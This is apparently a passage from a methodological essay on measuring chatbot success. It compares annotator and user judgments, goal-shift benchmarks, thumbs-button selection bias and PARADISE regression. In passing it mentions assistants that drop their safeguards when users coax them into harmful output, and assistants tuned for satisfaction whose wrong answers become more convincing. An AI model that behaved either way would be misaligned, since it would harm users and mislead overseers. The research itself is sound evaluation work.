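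These figures include chance agreement, which would be about 65% for two judges who each called 77.7% of goals successful. The experts checked whether the models had applied the guidelines correctly, not whether the employees had got what they needed. AIDA is also a favourable case for this kind of scoring, because many of its questions have a correct answer in a company document. Piskala and colleagues say the method is less suited to tasks such as writing emails, where quality depends on the user, so it would work poorly for the cover letter.

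AIDA's reported success rate rose from 63% to 79% over six months. Such a rise can be informative even if the scoring rule is too strict, but only if the rule stays the same. The reported procedure uses difficult cases to refine both the models' behaviour and the definition of quality, so some of the rise could come from changes in how the judges score.

### Scripted changes and a lenient measure of recovery

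Test designers can avoid having to detect a goal change by deciding in advance when it will happen. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail), many of them adapted from τ²-bench. Each task gives a simulated user an ordered list of goals. The user moves to the next goal at a natural point, such as after four turns on the same goal or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

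In one task, a bank customer asks to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. Rana and colleagues call this a goal shift, but the customer still wants the card unlocked. In the terms used above, the customer has added a goal rather than revised one. An agent that moved quickly to the dispute but forgot to unlock the card would have adapted to the new goal and failed the first one.

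The benchmark measures how many turns after a goal shift the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, use a relevant tool and achieve the result. In Rana and colleagues' example, the user changes goals at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the new goal at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and achieves the result at turn 15, which gives (2, 3, 5). If the agent never does one of these, that count is infinite.

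These three numbers show where an agent got stuck, but the recovery rate uses only the first. A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person. If an agent replied "I can help with that dispute" and never filed it, the shift would score (2, ∞, ∞) and still count as recovered. A shift would not count as recovered if the agent transferred the customer to the right department, even if that department settled the dispute.

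In the published results, recovery can far exceed success. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o, an older model, recovered from 92.2% of shifts, but its task score was 59.5%, even with credit for partly completed work. The recovery rate is better read as the share of shifts that the agent noticed and kept handling on its own. A stricter version would also require the third number to be finite, meaning that the agent achieved the new goal.

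Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users often announce the change, and that the tasks don't cover interleaved goals or gradual, unannounced changes. An agent could do well on these tests and still fail to notice that a user who says only "hmm, that's quite far out" has begun to care more about location than price.

### Changes that depend on the conversation

Several benchmarks from 2026 make the changes harder to follow, though most still use a script. Tack and colleagues start with a test question whose answer they know and place it at the end of the conversation. They invent earlier turns in which the user withholds a detail, gives a different value or works on a related task. They check the final answer with the original test, so they are applying the latest-version rule with no penalty for earlier mistakes. GPT 5.5's score on mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to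 80.5% with six changes.

Longer conversations could explain such a drop even if changing the goal did no harm. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They treat a goal as a set of conditions, and their simulated user can add, delete or replace one. By the end of the conversation, the user has withdrawn some conditions, and the grade would change if the assistant still obeyed them.

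The assistant scored 0.778 on average when it received the final goal in a single message, 0.734 when the goal stayed fixed over a conversation, and 0.469 when the goal changed over a conversation with the same number of turns. Length alone therefore accounts for little of the loss. Changing goals probably cause scoring errors too. A judge who misses the point in a long transcript where the user drops a condition will still hold the assistant to it.

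In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), Zhang, Chao and colleagues let the assistant's questions prompt changes in the user's goal, whereas the changes in the tests above don't depend on what the assistant says. Before the conversation, they prepare a network of related goals, each with a result that software can check. If the assistant asks about colour, for example, the simulated shopper may move to a neighbouring goal with a different colour. The shopper may also change goals as their patience runs out. The shopper doesn't state the new goal in full, so the assistant has to ask about it.

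This partly solves the problem of the traveller who hears about a scenic route, because the network can include a correct booking for each route. The traveller still can't form a goal the researchers didn't think of. The changes also make the tasks harder. On shop tasks from τ²-bench, an agent that asked clarifying questions succeeded in 86.9% of runs without the changes and 67.6% with them.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* separately reports failures in which the agent's result fits a goal the user has since abandoned. An ordinary success rate would not distinguish an agent that books a hotel the user no longer wants from one that can't book hotels at all. The distinction helps anyone trying to fix the agent, because the first needs to keep better track of the user's wishes and the second needs a working booking tool.

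To see whether such problems occur outside simulations, *Beyond Oracle Communication* also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform, each with at least two messages from a person. Two language models from different families judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Where the two fully agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between what the user had asked for and what they wanted. This figure includes people correcting a badly worded request, so it is not the share of users who changed their goal. It also leaves out sessions where the judges disagreed, and nobody asked the users what they had wanted.

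Wittig and colleagues studied real, unscripted chats in which student programmers chose an intention before starting. The students were supposed to start a new conversation whenever their intention changed, but they didn't always do so. When they departed from the chosen intention, they typically first did so in their second prompt. In 75% of the conversations meant for generating code, at least one prompt had a different purpose, often to ask about the programming language.

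Wittig and colleagues suggest that students who receive code then need to understand it, which would still serve the same goal. Splitting the conversation wherever the type of question changes would count "write this function" and "why does it use a loop here?" as two goals, although the student had only one. Under the every-turn rule, the code goal would then still count as a success if the explanation was wrong, whereas the whole goal would fail if both turns were in one segment.

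Goals also change between conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's aims shift over months as their lives change, which undermines evaluations that assume fixed preferences. Someone might ask for a marathon training plan in January and by March want only to run without knee pain. The January conversation can still count as a success, but an assistant would fail in March if it remembered the marathon and kept increasing the distances.

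## How often annotators agree with the users themselves

Annotators usually judge whether a conversation met the user's goal. Verberne's search assessors agreed with one another more than with the searchers. Testing whether the same is true of whole conversations requires labels from both users and outsiders. Few researchers have collected both, and most of those who did asked about satisfaction. The user's own rating is the obvious standard for satisfaction, even if users sometimes rate carelessly.

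Chu, Ai and colleagues made the fullest comparison of users' and annotators' judgments in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022). Over 45 days, 51 students and staff at a university asked their own questions in a chat window. Search assistants were not yet good enough to answer them, so 25 other people played the assistant, looking things up online and typing replies. This produced 1,131 conversations in Chinese, with about eight messages each. Right after each conversation, the user graded every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4.

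Nine annotators, in groups of three, graded the conversations as if they had been the user. They read each conversation to the end before grading its replies and then the whole. When a group disagreed, its members went through three rounds of revision:

1. Each annotator learned that the group disagreed, reread the conversation and could change the grade.
2. Each saw the other two's original grades and could change again.
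3. The three met and discussed the conversation until they agreed, or gave up.

Separately, a senior annotator, one of the researchers, read the written reasons and chose a final grade. The table compares the annotators' grades with one another, and their median grade with the user's grade for the whole conversation.

| Stage | Kappa among annotators | Same grade as the user | Same grade, top two grades merged |
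|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After rereading | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| After seeing the others' grades | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |
| Senior annotator's decision | – | 38% | 66% |

The annotators went from agreeing less than chance would produce to agreeing almost perfectly, while their agreement with the users hardly changed.

The table almost certainly leaves out the easier conversations. When all three annotators first gave the same grade, the user's grade matched theirs in 62% of conversations, and when only two agreed, it matched those two in 48%. These two groups made up at least 85% of the data, so the overall match must have been above 40%, but the table's figure before discussion is 33%. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 159, which is 14% of the 1,131 conversations. These were probably the conversations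 on which the annotators had differed most, since those most needed revision. The 33% figure is therefore too low for conversations in general. The table is still a fair test of discussion, because researchers use discussion for such cases. If the total was 159, discussion raised the number of matches with users from 53 to 55.

### How a group can agree without getting closer to the user

In an invented example, three annotators label four conversations by whether the user was satisfied, and in each discussion the two who agree persuade the third.

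| Conversation | First labels | Labels after discussion | User's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | yes |
| 2 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | no |
| 3 | no, no, yes | no, no, no | yes |
| 4 | no, no, yes | no, no, no | no |

Kappa between the annotators rises from −0.33 to 1 after discussion, but six of their twelve individual labels match the user's both before and after. In conversations 2 and 3, the annotator who changed their label had been right.

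Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a wrong date from the assistant that only one annotator noticed, but it can't supply a fact about the user that isn't in the transcript. The majority didn't always win. Chu and colleagues found that a lone annotator who had given a lower grade was more likely to persuade the group than one who had given a higher grade, probably because the lower grade came with a specific complaint.

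A majority vote has the same weakness. When two annotators agreed and the third didn't, the user agreed with the majority 48% of the time, with the third annotator 37% and with neither 15%. With the grades grouped into two categories, 0 to 2 and 3 to 4, the user agreed with the lone annotator in 36% of split votes. A two-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence, and a scorer who stores only the winning label can't later tell a split vote from a unanimous one.

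Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping the annotators who disagree. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, hired 40 people to rate satisfaction in 6,800 dialogues from five datasets, including MultiWOZ. They removed annotators who were inconsistent with the rest and reported a kappa of 0.574. It is sensible to remove careless workers, but removing dissenters raises kappa even if they disagreed because they had noticed something. Nobody had asked the users, so the labels record how the conversations looked to outsiders who tended to agree with each other.

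Newer work still relies on consensus. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, two of the researchers rated how successful each session was. They averaged their ratings, or agreed on one together if they differed by more than 20 points, and used the result as the gold standard for testing language models. A model that matches this standard judges sessions as the researchers do, but it may still be wrong about whether the programmer got working code, which the programmer could have reported.

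### What the annotators missed

Chu and colleagues looked closely at 33 conversations in which the user's grade and the annotators' differed by at least two points. In 29 of them the user had given the lower grade.

Of these 29 users, 21 had left a suggestion that explained the grade. Eight found the replies too short to be useful and three found them too long. Two said the replies barely addressed the question, two found them one-sided, and two waited too long for an answer. The other four complained, one each, of an aggressive tone, outdated information, muddled presentation and the lack of a clarifying question.

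Annotators could see how long the replies were, but they couldn't know how much detail the user needed. Two lines about visa rules may be enough for someone who is curious but not for someone who flies on Friday. Annotators would also notice out-of-date information only if they knew the subject or checked it. Some of the other problems users complained about were visible to anyone, and the annotators either missed them or minded them less.

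The annotators gave a lower grade than the user in four conversations. They thought two of the replies were too short and one was barely relevant. In the fourth conversation, the user had made the same criticism as the annotators but still gave a high grade.

If the imbalance of 29 to 4 held more widely, satisfaction rates from annotators would be too high. Chu and colleagues picked these conversations because the gap was wide, so the overall error can't be estimated from them. But the direction fits the positivity bias that Siro and colleagues reported among workers who couldn't see the person's request.

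### Fewer grades, and comparisons within one user

Merging the top two grades raised the match with users from 33% to 62%. Part of that gain is automatic, because merging grades can never turn a match into a mismatch. But the annotators' first kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from −0.13 to 0.12, and it reached 0.17 with only two categories. Neither users nor annotators seem to share a clear line between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Chu and colleagues recommend two or three grades. Using so few loses little information when the aim is a success rate, which needs only a yes or a no.

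Annotators also disagree because some score more strictly than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowd workers to rate film-recommendation dialogues from the point of view of the person seeking a film. The workers scored 18 qualities, such as accuracy, satisfaction and rapport, from 1 to 5, and each of the 200 dialogues received at least four usable sets of ratings. For satisfaction, reliability was zero by a measure that required workers to give the same absolute scores. When Müller and colleagues accounted for how strict each worker was, the reliability of a single rating rose to 0.30, so the workers partly agreed about which dialogues were better.

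Averaging several workers helps. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.30 and about five workers per dialogue, this gives the reliability of 0.69 that Müller and colleagues report. If the workers' errors are random, the correlation between their average rating and any other measure, including the users' own ratings, can't exceed the square root of the average's reliability. That limit is about 0.55 for one worker and 0.83 for five. Hiring more workers raises the limit, but the actual correlation stays low if they all misread the user in the same way. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the original film-seekers, so their study can't show how close to the limit the workers came.

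Asking a worker four questions provides closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the workers' scores for satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell together. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a worker forms one overall impression and uses it to answer every question.

Users also differ in how strictly they grade, but comparing only conversations from the same person removes that difference. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether the annotators put them in the same order. They did so for 71% or 77% of pairs, depending on how their three votes were combined. Guessing would get about half right, so the annotators' votes carry a real but moderate signal. Discussion again did not help, and the two figures afterwards were 71% and 72%.

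In a related test, the task was to pick the satisfactory conversation from a pair by the same user, one satisfactory and one not. The annotators' first grades for whole conversations were right 65% of the time. A model that combined their grades for single replies with signs of when users carried on or stopped was right 70% of the time. Formulas that used the user's own grades for single replies were right 86% to 88% of the time. The users had an advantage, because they had graded the replies just before grading the whole conversation and probably based the overall grade on those. Even so, the gap is wide, and combining the annotators' grades in a better way closed little of it.

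### Single replies and whole conversations

The highest agreement between annotators and users is on single responses, in a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Two papers report the results, with slightly different figures: *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019). Eight users each tried to achieve 30 goals set by the researchers. For half the goals, the users rated each response by itself from 1 to 5. For the other half, after each turn, they rated the interaction so far. Two groups of three annotators then rated the same turns, one group using each method.

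| What people rated | Turns | Correlation among annotators | Correlation between annotators and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single response | 950 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| The interaction so far | 700 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

Disagreement among the annotators explains only part of the low correlation in the second row. By the formula above, averaging three annotators who correlate at 0.20 gives a reliability of about 0.43, which would allow a correlation with users of up to about 0.65. The observed correlation is half that. The users' own ratings may also have been noisy, since Bodigutla and colleagues had already dropped turns on which users were unsure what to answer.

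Rating a response was easier than rating the interaction so far. The scale had concrete definitions, from failing to understand the request to satisfying it completely and efficiently. Annotators could see the rest of the conversation, including whether the user rephrased the request or sounded annoyed, and didn't have to keep a running score. Those who rated the interaction so far also had to mark where the user began an unrelated goal. Their kappa for this was only 0.16, so they were often grading progress towards different goals.

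The 0.76 correlation means that annotators' and users' ratings tended to rise and fall together, but annotators who always scored one point too high could still correlate perfectly with users. The two methods also covered different goals, which could explain some of the contrast. And because the researchers set the goals, the users had few conditions of their own to leave unstated. A user with a real reason for asking could judge the same response by a condition the annotators didn't know about.

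In Chu and colleagues' study, the users did have their own reasons, and agreement was higher for single replies than for whole conversations by a much smaller margin. Among the disputed cases, the annotators' first grades matched the user's for 39% of replies and 33% of whole conversations. Merging the top two grades raised these figures to 68% and 62%.

Labels for single replies also measure something narrower than a success rate, which is the share of conversations that met the user's goal. An annotator and the user could agree that every reply in the cover-letter conversation was good, even though the letter was still too long for the form.

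### People judging their own searches

Studies of satisfaction treat the user's rating as correct by definition. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested whether the person who made a query is in fact the better judge of its results. They asked paid assessors in the United States to pick queries from their own Google history, and collected 23,530 queries with known owners. For each query they built two lists of ten results, one better on average than the other. They usually made the worse list by damaging Google's ranking. The owner and five other assessors, who were not told whose query it was, each chose the list they would prefer if they had typed the query.

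Owners chose the better list more often in all five experiments of this kind, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first, second and fifth experiments in the table. The last two columns show how many assessors each group would need to show reliably that one list was better.

| How the worse list differed | Non-owners needed | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results ranked 42 to 50 replaced those ranked 12 to 20 | 24 | 19 |
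| Two results near the top swapped with two lower down | 322 | 191 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 inserted among results 12 to 20 | 1,545 | 1,381 |
| Results for the query with its third word removed | 43 | 24 |

Having query owners judge the results reduced the number of assessors needed most, by 44%, in the last experiment, where the worse list answered a version of the query with a word missing. That makes sense, because the owner knows why the word was there. The reductions were large even though accuracy differed by at most about 0.05 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse list) to 1. This is because the number of assessors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average score. Raising that score from 0.10 to 0.14, for example, nearly halves the number.

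Outsiders, then, can usually tell which of two systems is better, but it takes more of them. Earlier work on search supports this. Chouldechova and Mease cite a 2000 study in which Ellen Voorhees found that having a topic's author judge the results made little difference to how retrieval systems compared. *Evaluating the Cranfield Paradigm for Conversational Search Systems* (Fu, Yilmaz and Lipani, 2022) compared satisfaction ratings from users of conversational search with ratings from crowd workers. According to Chu and colleagues, the two agreed only weakly but showed similar patterns. Such labels may be good enough to compare two assistants over thousands of conversations but too poor to identify which conversations failed.

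Outsiders can get a comparison wrong too. In a sixth experiment, Chouldechova and Mease tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners and measurements from live traffic were roughly neutral. They couldn't disclose the change, so nobody else can check the explanation. Still, a team that relied on non-owners might have rejected a harmless change.

Expertise in a topic may partly make up for not being the person who set the goal. In a 2008 study by Bailey and colleagues, which Chouldechova and Mease also review, topic experts agreed more than non-experts did with the people who had written the search topics. In *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022), 24 students who were neither topic experts nor topic writers judged results for 160 topics. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, was 0.425. Leaving out any one student moved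 it only between 0.417 and 0.432, so no single student was responsible for the disagreement. According to the paper, the students' labels may still be less reliable than the topic writers' own would have been.

### Conversations with language models

Recent studies of language model assistants address parts of the question, but they don't repeat Chu and colleagues' comparison for whole conversations. Ma and colleagues' annotators, for instance, guessed chatbot users' motives and feelings, not whether the conversation had succeeded.

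For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations that 11 people had with language models, on topics drawn at random from a list. After each conversation, the participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the assistant had done at each turn and what they would have preferred it to do. Eleven language models then read the conversations and predicted the answers. Every model was more accurate about what the assistant had done (at least 83% correct) than about what the participant would have preferred (77% to 83%). When asked which of two responses the participant liked more, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human annotators might do better or worse than the models, but they would probably also find preferences harder to judge, since participants often don't state them in the conversation.

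In *PersonaCUABench*, two people and a language model estimated how satisfied simulated users would be with an agent's work. The simulated users also rated the work against the full need they had been given, and their ratings separated successful results from failed ones better than the outside raters' did. Their advantage came from knowing the goal, which a real user would also know, though simulated users may be poor copies of people.

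The details of Chu and colleagues' results would probably be different for current chatbots. Their human assistants were sometimes slow and often terse, whereas a current chatbot is more likely to annoy people by writing too much. Repeating the study would require little more than a pop-up question at the end of each chat, "Did you get what you came for?", and annotators who answer the same question without seeing the user's reply.

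## What users' own reports can settle

Researchers can get a user's own label by showing a pop-up question at the end of a chat, asking for the goal before the chat starts, following up days later, counting presses of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or looking for a reaction in the user's next message. The choice affects which users answer and how much they know about the result when they do.

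| Method | Cost | Who answers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated before the chat | Delays every user who is asked | Nearly everyone, if the question is compulsory | Users explain themselves better than usual, and the answer misses goals that form later |
| Question at the end | A short interruption | People who haven't already left | Users haven't yet tried out the result |
| Later follow-up | Contact details and a second request | People who can be reached and still care | Users may remember the goal as whatever they got |
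| Thumbs button | Almost nothing | Very few people, often annoyed ones | Failures are over-represented |
| Next message | Nothing for the user, but someone has to interpret it | People who write again | Silent disappointment looks like success |

### Before, after and much later

If users write down their goal before the chat, the assistant's replies can't influence what they write, but writing it down can change the chat. A user who has just typed "a letter of at most 300 words" will probably mention the limit to the assistant too. The limit is then no longer unstated, so these chats should succeed more often than ordinary ones. People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, raises this concern about datasets whose users had to agree in advance to share their chats.

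At the end of a chat, users still remember what they wanted but, like the cover-letter user, often can't yet tell whether they have it. Software also has trouble detecting when a chat has ended, because many people leave without saying so. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that 63% contained only one message from the user. A pop-up that waited for users to sign off would miss most of these people.

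A user asked in a follow-up knows whether the form accepted the letter, but their memory of the goal may have changed. A week later, someone who wanted a central hotel but settled for one on the ring road may remember mainly wanting somewhere cheap. This would be hindsight error by the user, and it is unclear how common it is. Sappelli and colleagues limited the problem by having searchers label queries from the past 48 hours. A safer design would ask users for their goal straight after the chat, then show them that answer when asking about the outcome later.

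### Who presses the button

Thumbs buttons take little effort to use, but people rarely use them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who regularly used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread across about 2% of conversations.

A small sample would be tolerable if it were random. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people click when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. Let q be the true share of good conversations, a the chance that a user clicks after a good one, and b the chance after a bad one. If everyone who clicks gives an honest verdict, then

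share of thumbs-up = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose 83% of 10,000 conversations are good, and users click thumbs-up after 1% of the good ones and thumbs-down after 9.5% of the bad ones. The company receives 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, so 34% of its ratings are positive. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose success rate was 34% by raw ratings and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier publication of their own method, so it shows how large the bias could be but doesn't establish how large it was.

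The ratings alone can't establish the true success rate. If users were equally likely to click after good and bad conversations, the same 34% would be the true rate. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same counts. In their simulations, raw ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it rough information about how often users click. Without it, the error was still 22 to 33 points.

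Asking a random sample of users would supply some of the missing information if most of them replied. A company could also track the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, but that share could rise either because the assistant improved or because its unhappiest users left.

### What the next message gives away

Users react to replies far more often in words than with buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 150 messages by hand, and the model matched their agreed labels 75% of the time. That figure measures only how well the model recognised sentiment, and Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be happy with a subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one.

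Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, as did 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat. The WildChat figures are a better guide to how common feedback is, because other researchers had already selected the LMSYS conversations for containing it.

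The gap between 8% of turns and more than half comes largely from the definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues counted praise as positive feedback and four kinds of message as negative: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. By this definition, a user who asks for a label on a chart's vertical axis has given negative feedback, but the message doesn't show whether the user wanted the label from the start or thought of it only after seeing the chart.

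Liu and colleagues describe this feedback as noisy, and several of their results support that. Praise was rare, and in LMSYS it often came from people encouraging the model to produce harmful material, so a thank-you could mean the assistant had dropped its safeguards. GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, was also poor at detecting feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A current model would probably do better, but it would still need a rule for the chart label.

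Knowing what users complained about didn't reliably lead to better replies either. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone. They then trained smaller models on the rewritten replies. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4.

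Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate such rewrites. In their tests on real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when a language model compared the two rewrites and saw only the original request, it often preferred the one that left the problem in place. The exact rates are uncertain because a model decided whether each complaint was resolved, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The explanation is still plausible, since a judge that hasn't seen the complaint has little basis for preferring the rewrite that fixes it.

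Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, about 48% of the total. They excluded cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later explains that it should be vegan. Excluding them makes sense for training a general model, but someone scoring the conversation would want to keep them. "It should be vegan" states a condition of this user's goal in the user's own words, which the user didn't mention until the first recipe prompted it.

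Users who say nothing are a bigger problem. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label their WildChat sample, and it marked 62,557 conversations as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the problem was plainly visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Some of the silence is unavoidable, since a user who sends only one message never reacts to the reply, but the silent share was still 50% among conversations with several user messages. These figures depend on the model's labels, which sometimes relied on guesses about the user's goal and were not checked with the users.

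*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect a user's disappointment with a ChatGPT reply from the user's next message. It used a smaller dataset in which users had themselves marked the replies that disappointed them. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed a marked reply. The researchers scored each model by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that were correctly flagged, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and a small model trained on the data scored 33%.

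The small model did almost as well, at 32%, when it read only the assistant's reply. The user's reaction added very little, though a larger dataset might reveal more. One disappointed user, who had asked for Instagram profile text for a watch shop, wrote only "SHORTER". The cover-letter user might have sent the same word while content with the draft so far.

### Knowing the goal but not the answer

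Even a complete and honest report from the user can't always settle whether a conversation met their goal. The user is the authority on what they wanted, but whether they got it may depend on facts they can't judge, which is often why they asked for help.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, measured how far apart accuracy and satisfaction can be. They recruited 49 programmers, 41 of them for the main study, to check a medical records system against requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. These were non-functional requirements (NFRs), which are hard to test automatically because they describe qualities of a whole system, such as security. The programmers asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, about each requirement, then rated its answers about how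 well the system met the requirement, why, and where the relevant code was.

Two experts had worked out answers independently and settled their differences by discussion. The table compares the programmers' ratings with how closely the assistant's answers matched the experts'. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it gave.

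| Part of the answer | Programmers' average rating (3 = agree, 4 = strongly agree) | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| How well the system meets the requirement | 3.27 | F1 of 0.381 |
| The reasoning | 3.31 | Text similarity of 0.520 |
| The location of the code | 3.34 | F1 of 0.203 |

The programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of the answers, depending on the part. One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords, but the assistant pointed to a file that handles resetting them. The programmer still chose "strongly agree", presumably because the file was about passwords and the answer seemed plausible.

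The gap is real, but the table's columns use different scales, so comparing 91% agreement with an F1 of 0.381 can't show what share of wrong answers programmers accepted. The first row has four levels, and an answer of "weakly satisfied" where the experts chose "satisfied" counts as fully wrong. The figure for reasoning measures similarity of wording, so a correct explanation in different words could score badly. The score for code location may instead be too high. The study reports precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142, and an F1 averaged over the same cases can't exceed the midpoint of those two, about 0.147. Whichever figure is right, the assistant seldom identified the code the experts chose, even though programmers rated this part highest.

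These programmers knew what they were meant to find out. They lacked knowledge about privacy law and an unfamiliar program, so asking them to describe the goal more fully would not have helped.

### PARADISE and the weight of success

The SIGDIAL conference paper by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also asked whether being right made the programmers more satisfied. For this it used a method from 1997, which Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, devised to compare spoken dialogue systems. Their aim was to combine success and inconvenience in one score, with users' satisfaction determining how much each matters:

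performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances spent correcting misunderstandings. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each measure counts. The function N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation puts seconds, turns and kappas on a comparable scale.

Walker and colleagues measure task success with kappa, which is the agreement between the conversation and an answer key, corrected for chance. In their example, the key for one task specifies a train from Turin to Milan, in the evening, leaving at 8pm. Over 100 conversations with four such values each, system A matches the key on 318 of 400 values (79.5%). They estimate chance agreement from how often each value appears in the keys, which gives 7.9%, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.777. System B matches on 236 values and has a kappa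 of 0.555. Walker and colleagues note that pooling the four attributes inflates both scores because it underestimates chance agreement for attributes with few options, such as "morning" or "evening", where a guess is right half the time.

The weights come from a linear regression, which finds the values that best predict users' satisfaction ratings. With invented data from 16 users, the result is

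performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

where "repairs" is the number of utterances spent on fixing misunderstandings. A change of one standard deviation in repairs matters almost twice as much as the same change in success. System A's users have the higher average kappa (0.83 against 0.66) but sit through 27 repair utterances on average, compared with about 10 for B. B therefore scores 0.44 and A scores −0.44, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

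A company that wanted satisfied users might reasonably prefer B, but one that wanted a success rate should look at kappa alone, because the combined score ranks the less successful system higher. PARADISE also can't be used to infer success from satisfaction. Its kappa requires a written goal, which ordinary chat logs lack. Once researchers know the weights, they can predict satisfaction without asking users, but Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that the weights hold for other systems or tasks. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, researchers now use the method much less, because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

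Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues began with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and repeatedly removed the least significant one until three remained. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were longer and when it spent more turns supplying information, and higher when it took the initiative more often. Task success was the last predictor they removed. They conclude that whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction.

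That conclusion is stronger than the regression can support. The regression used only 32 conversations. In an ordinary regression, 21 columns of random numbers would on average explain 21/31, or 68%, of the variation in 32 ratings. The real predictors explained about 73% near the start of the process, which is hardly better. By the end, the three remaining predictors explained 42%, far more than three random columns would. But they had been chosen from 21 because they fitted these particular ratings, so their significance levels are too optimistic.

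Task success was dropped from the model, with a p-value of 0.134. With so few conversations, success could matter a good deal and still miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The success measure also looks doubtful, since its highest recorded value is 1.80 and a kappa can't exceed 1. The predictors that stayed in the model are hard to interpret too. The number of turns spent supplying information was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of turns (0.98), so users may have disliked long conversations rather than the information itself.

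The direct comparison with the experts is much better evidence than the regression. It shows that these users' approval indicated little about accuracy, whatever their reasons for approving. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an assistant to maximise their satisfaction formula, because this might just make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing.

### Splitting the label

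It makes sense to split the labeling rather than ask one person to do all of it. The user supplies the goal and its conditions, and a competent checker decides whether the result meets them. The checker may be an expert, a program or, for some conditions, the user, and the cover letter needs all three.

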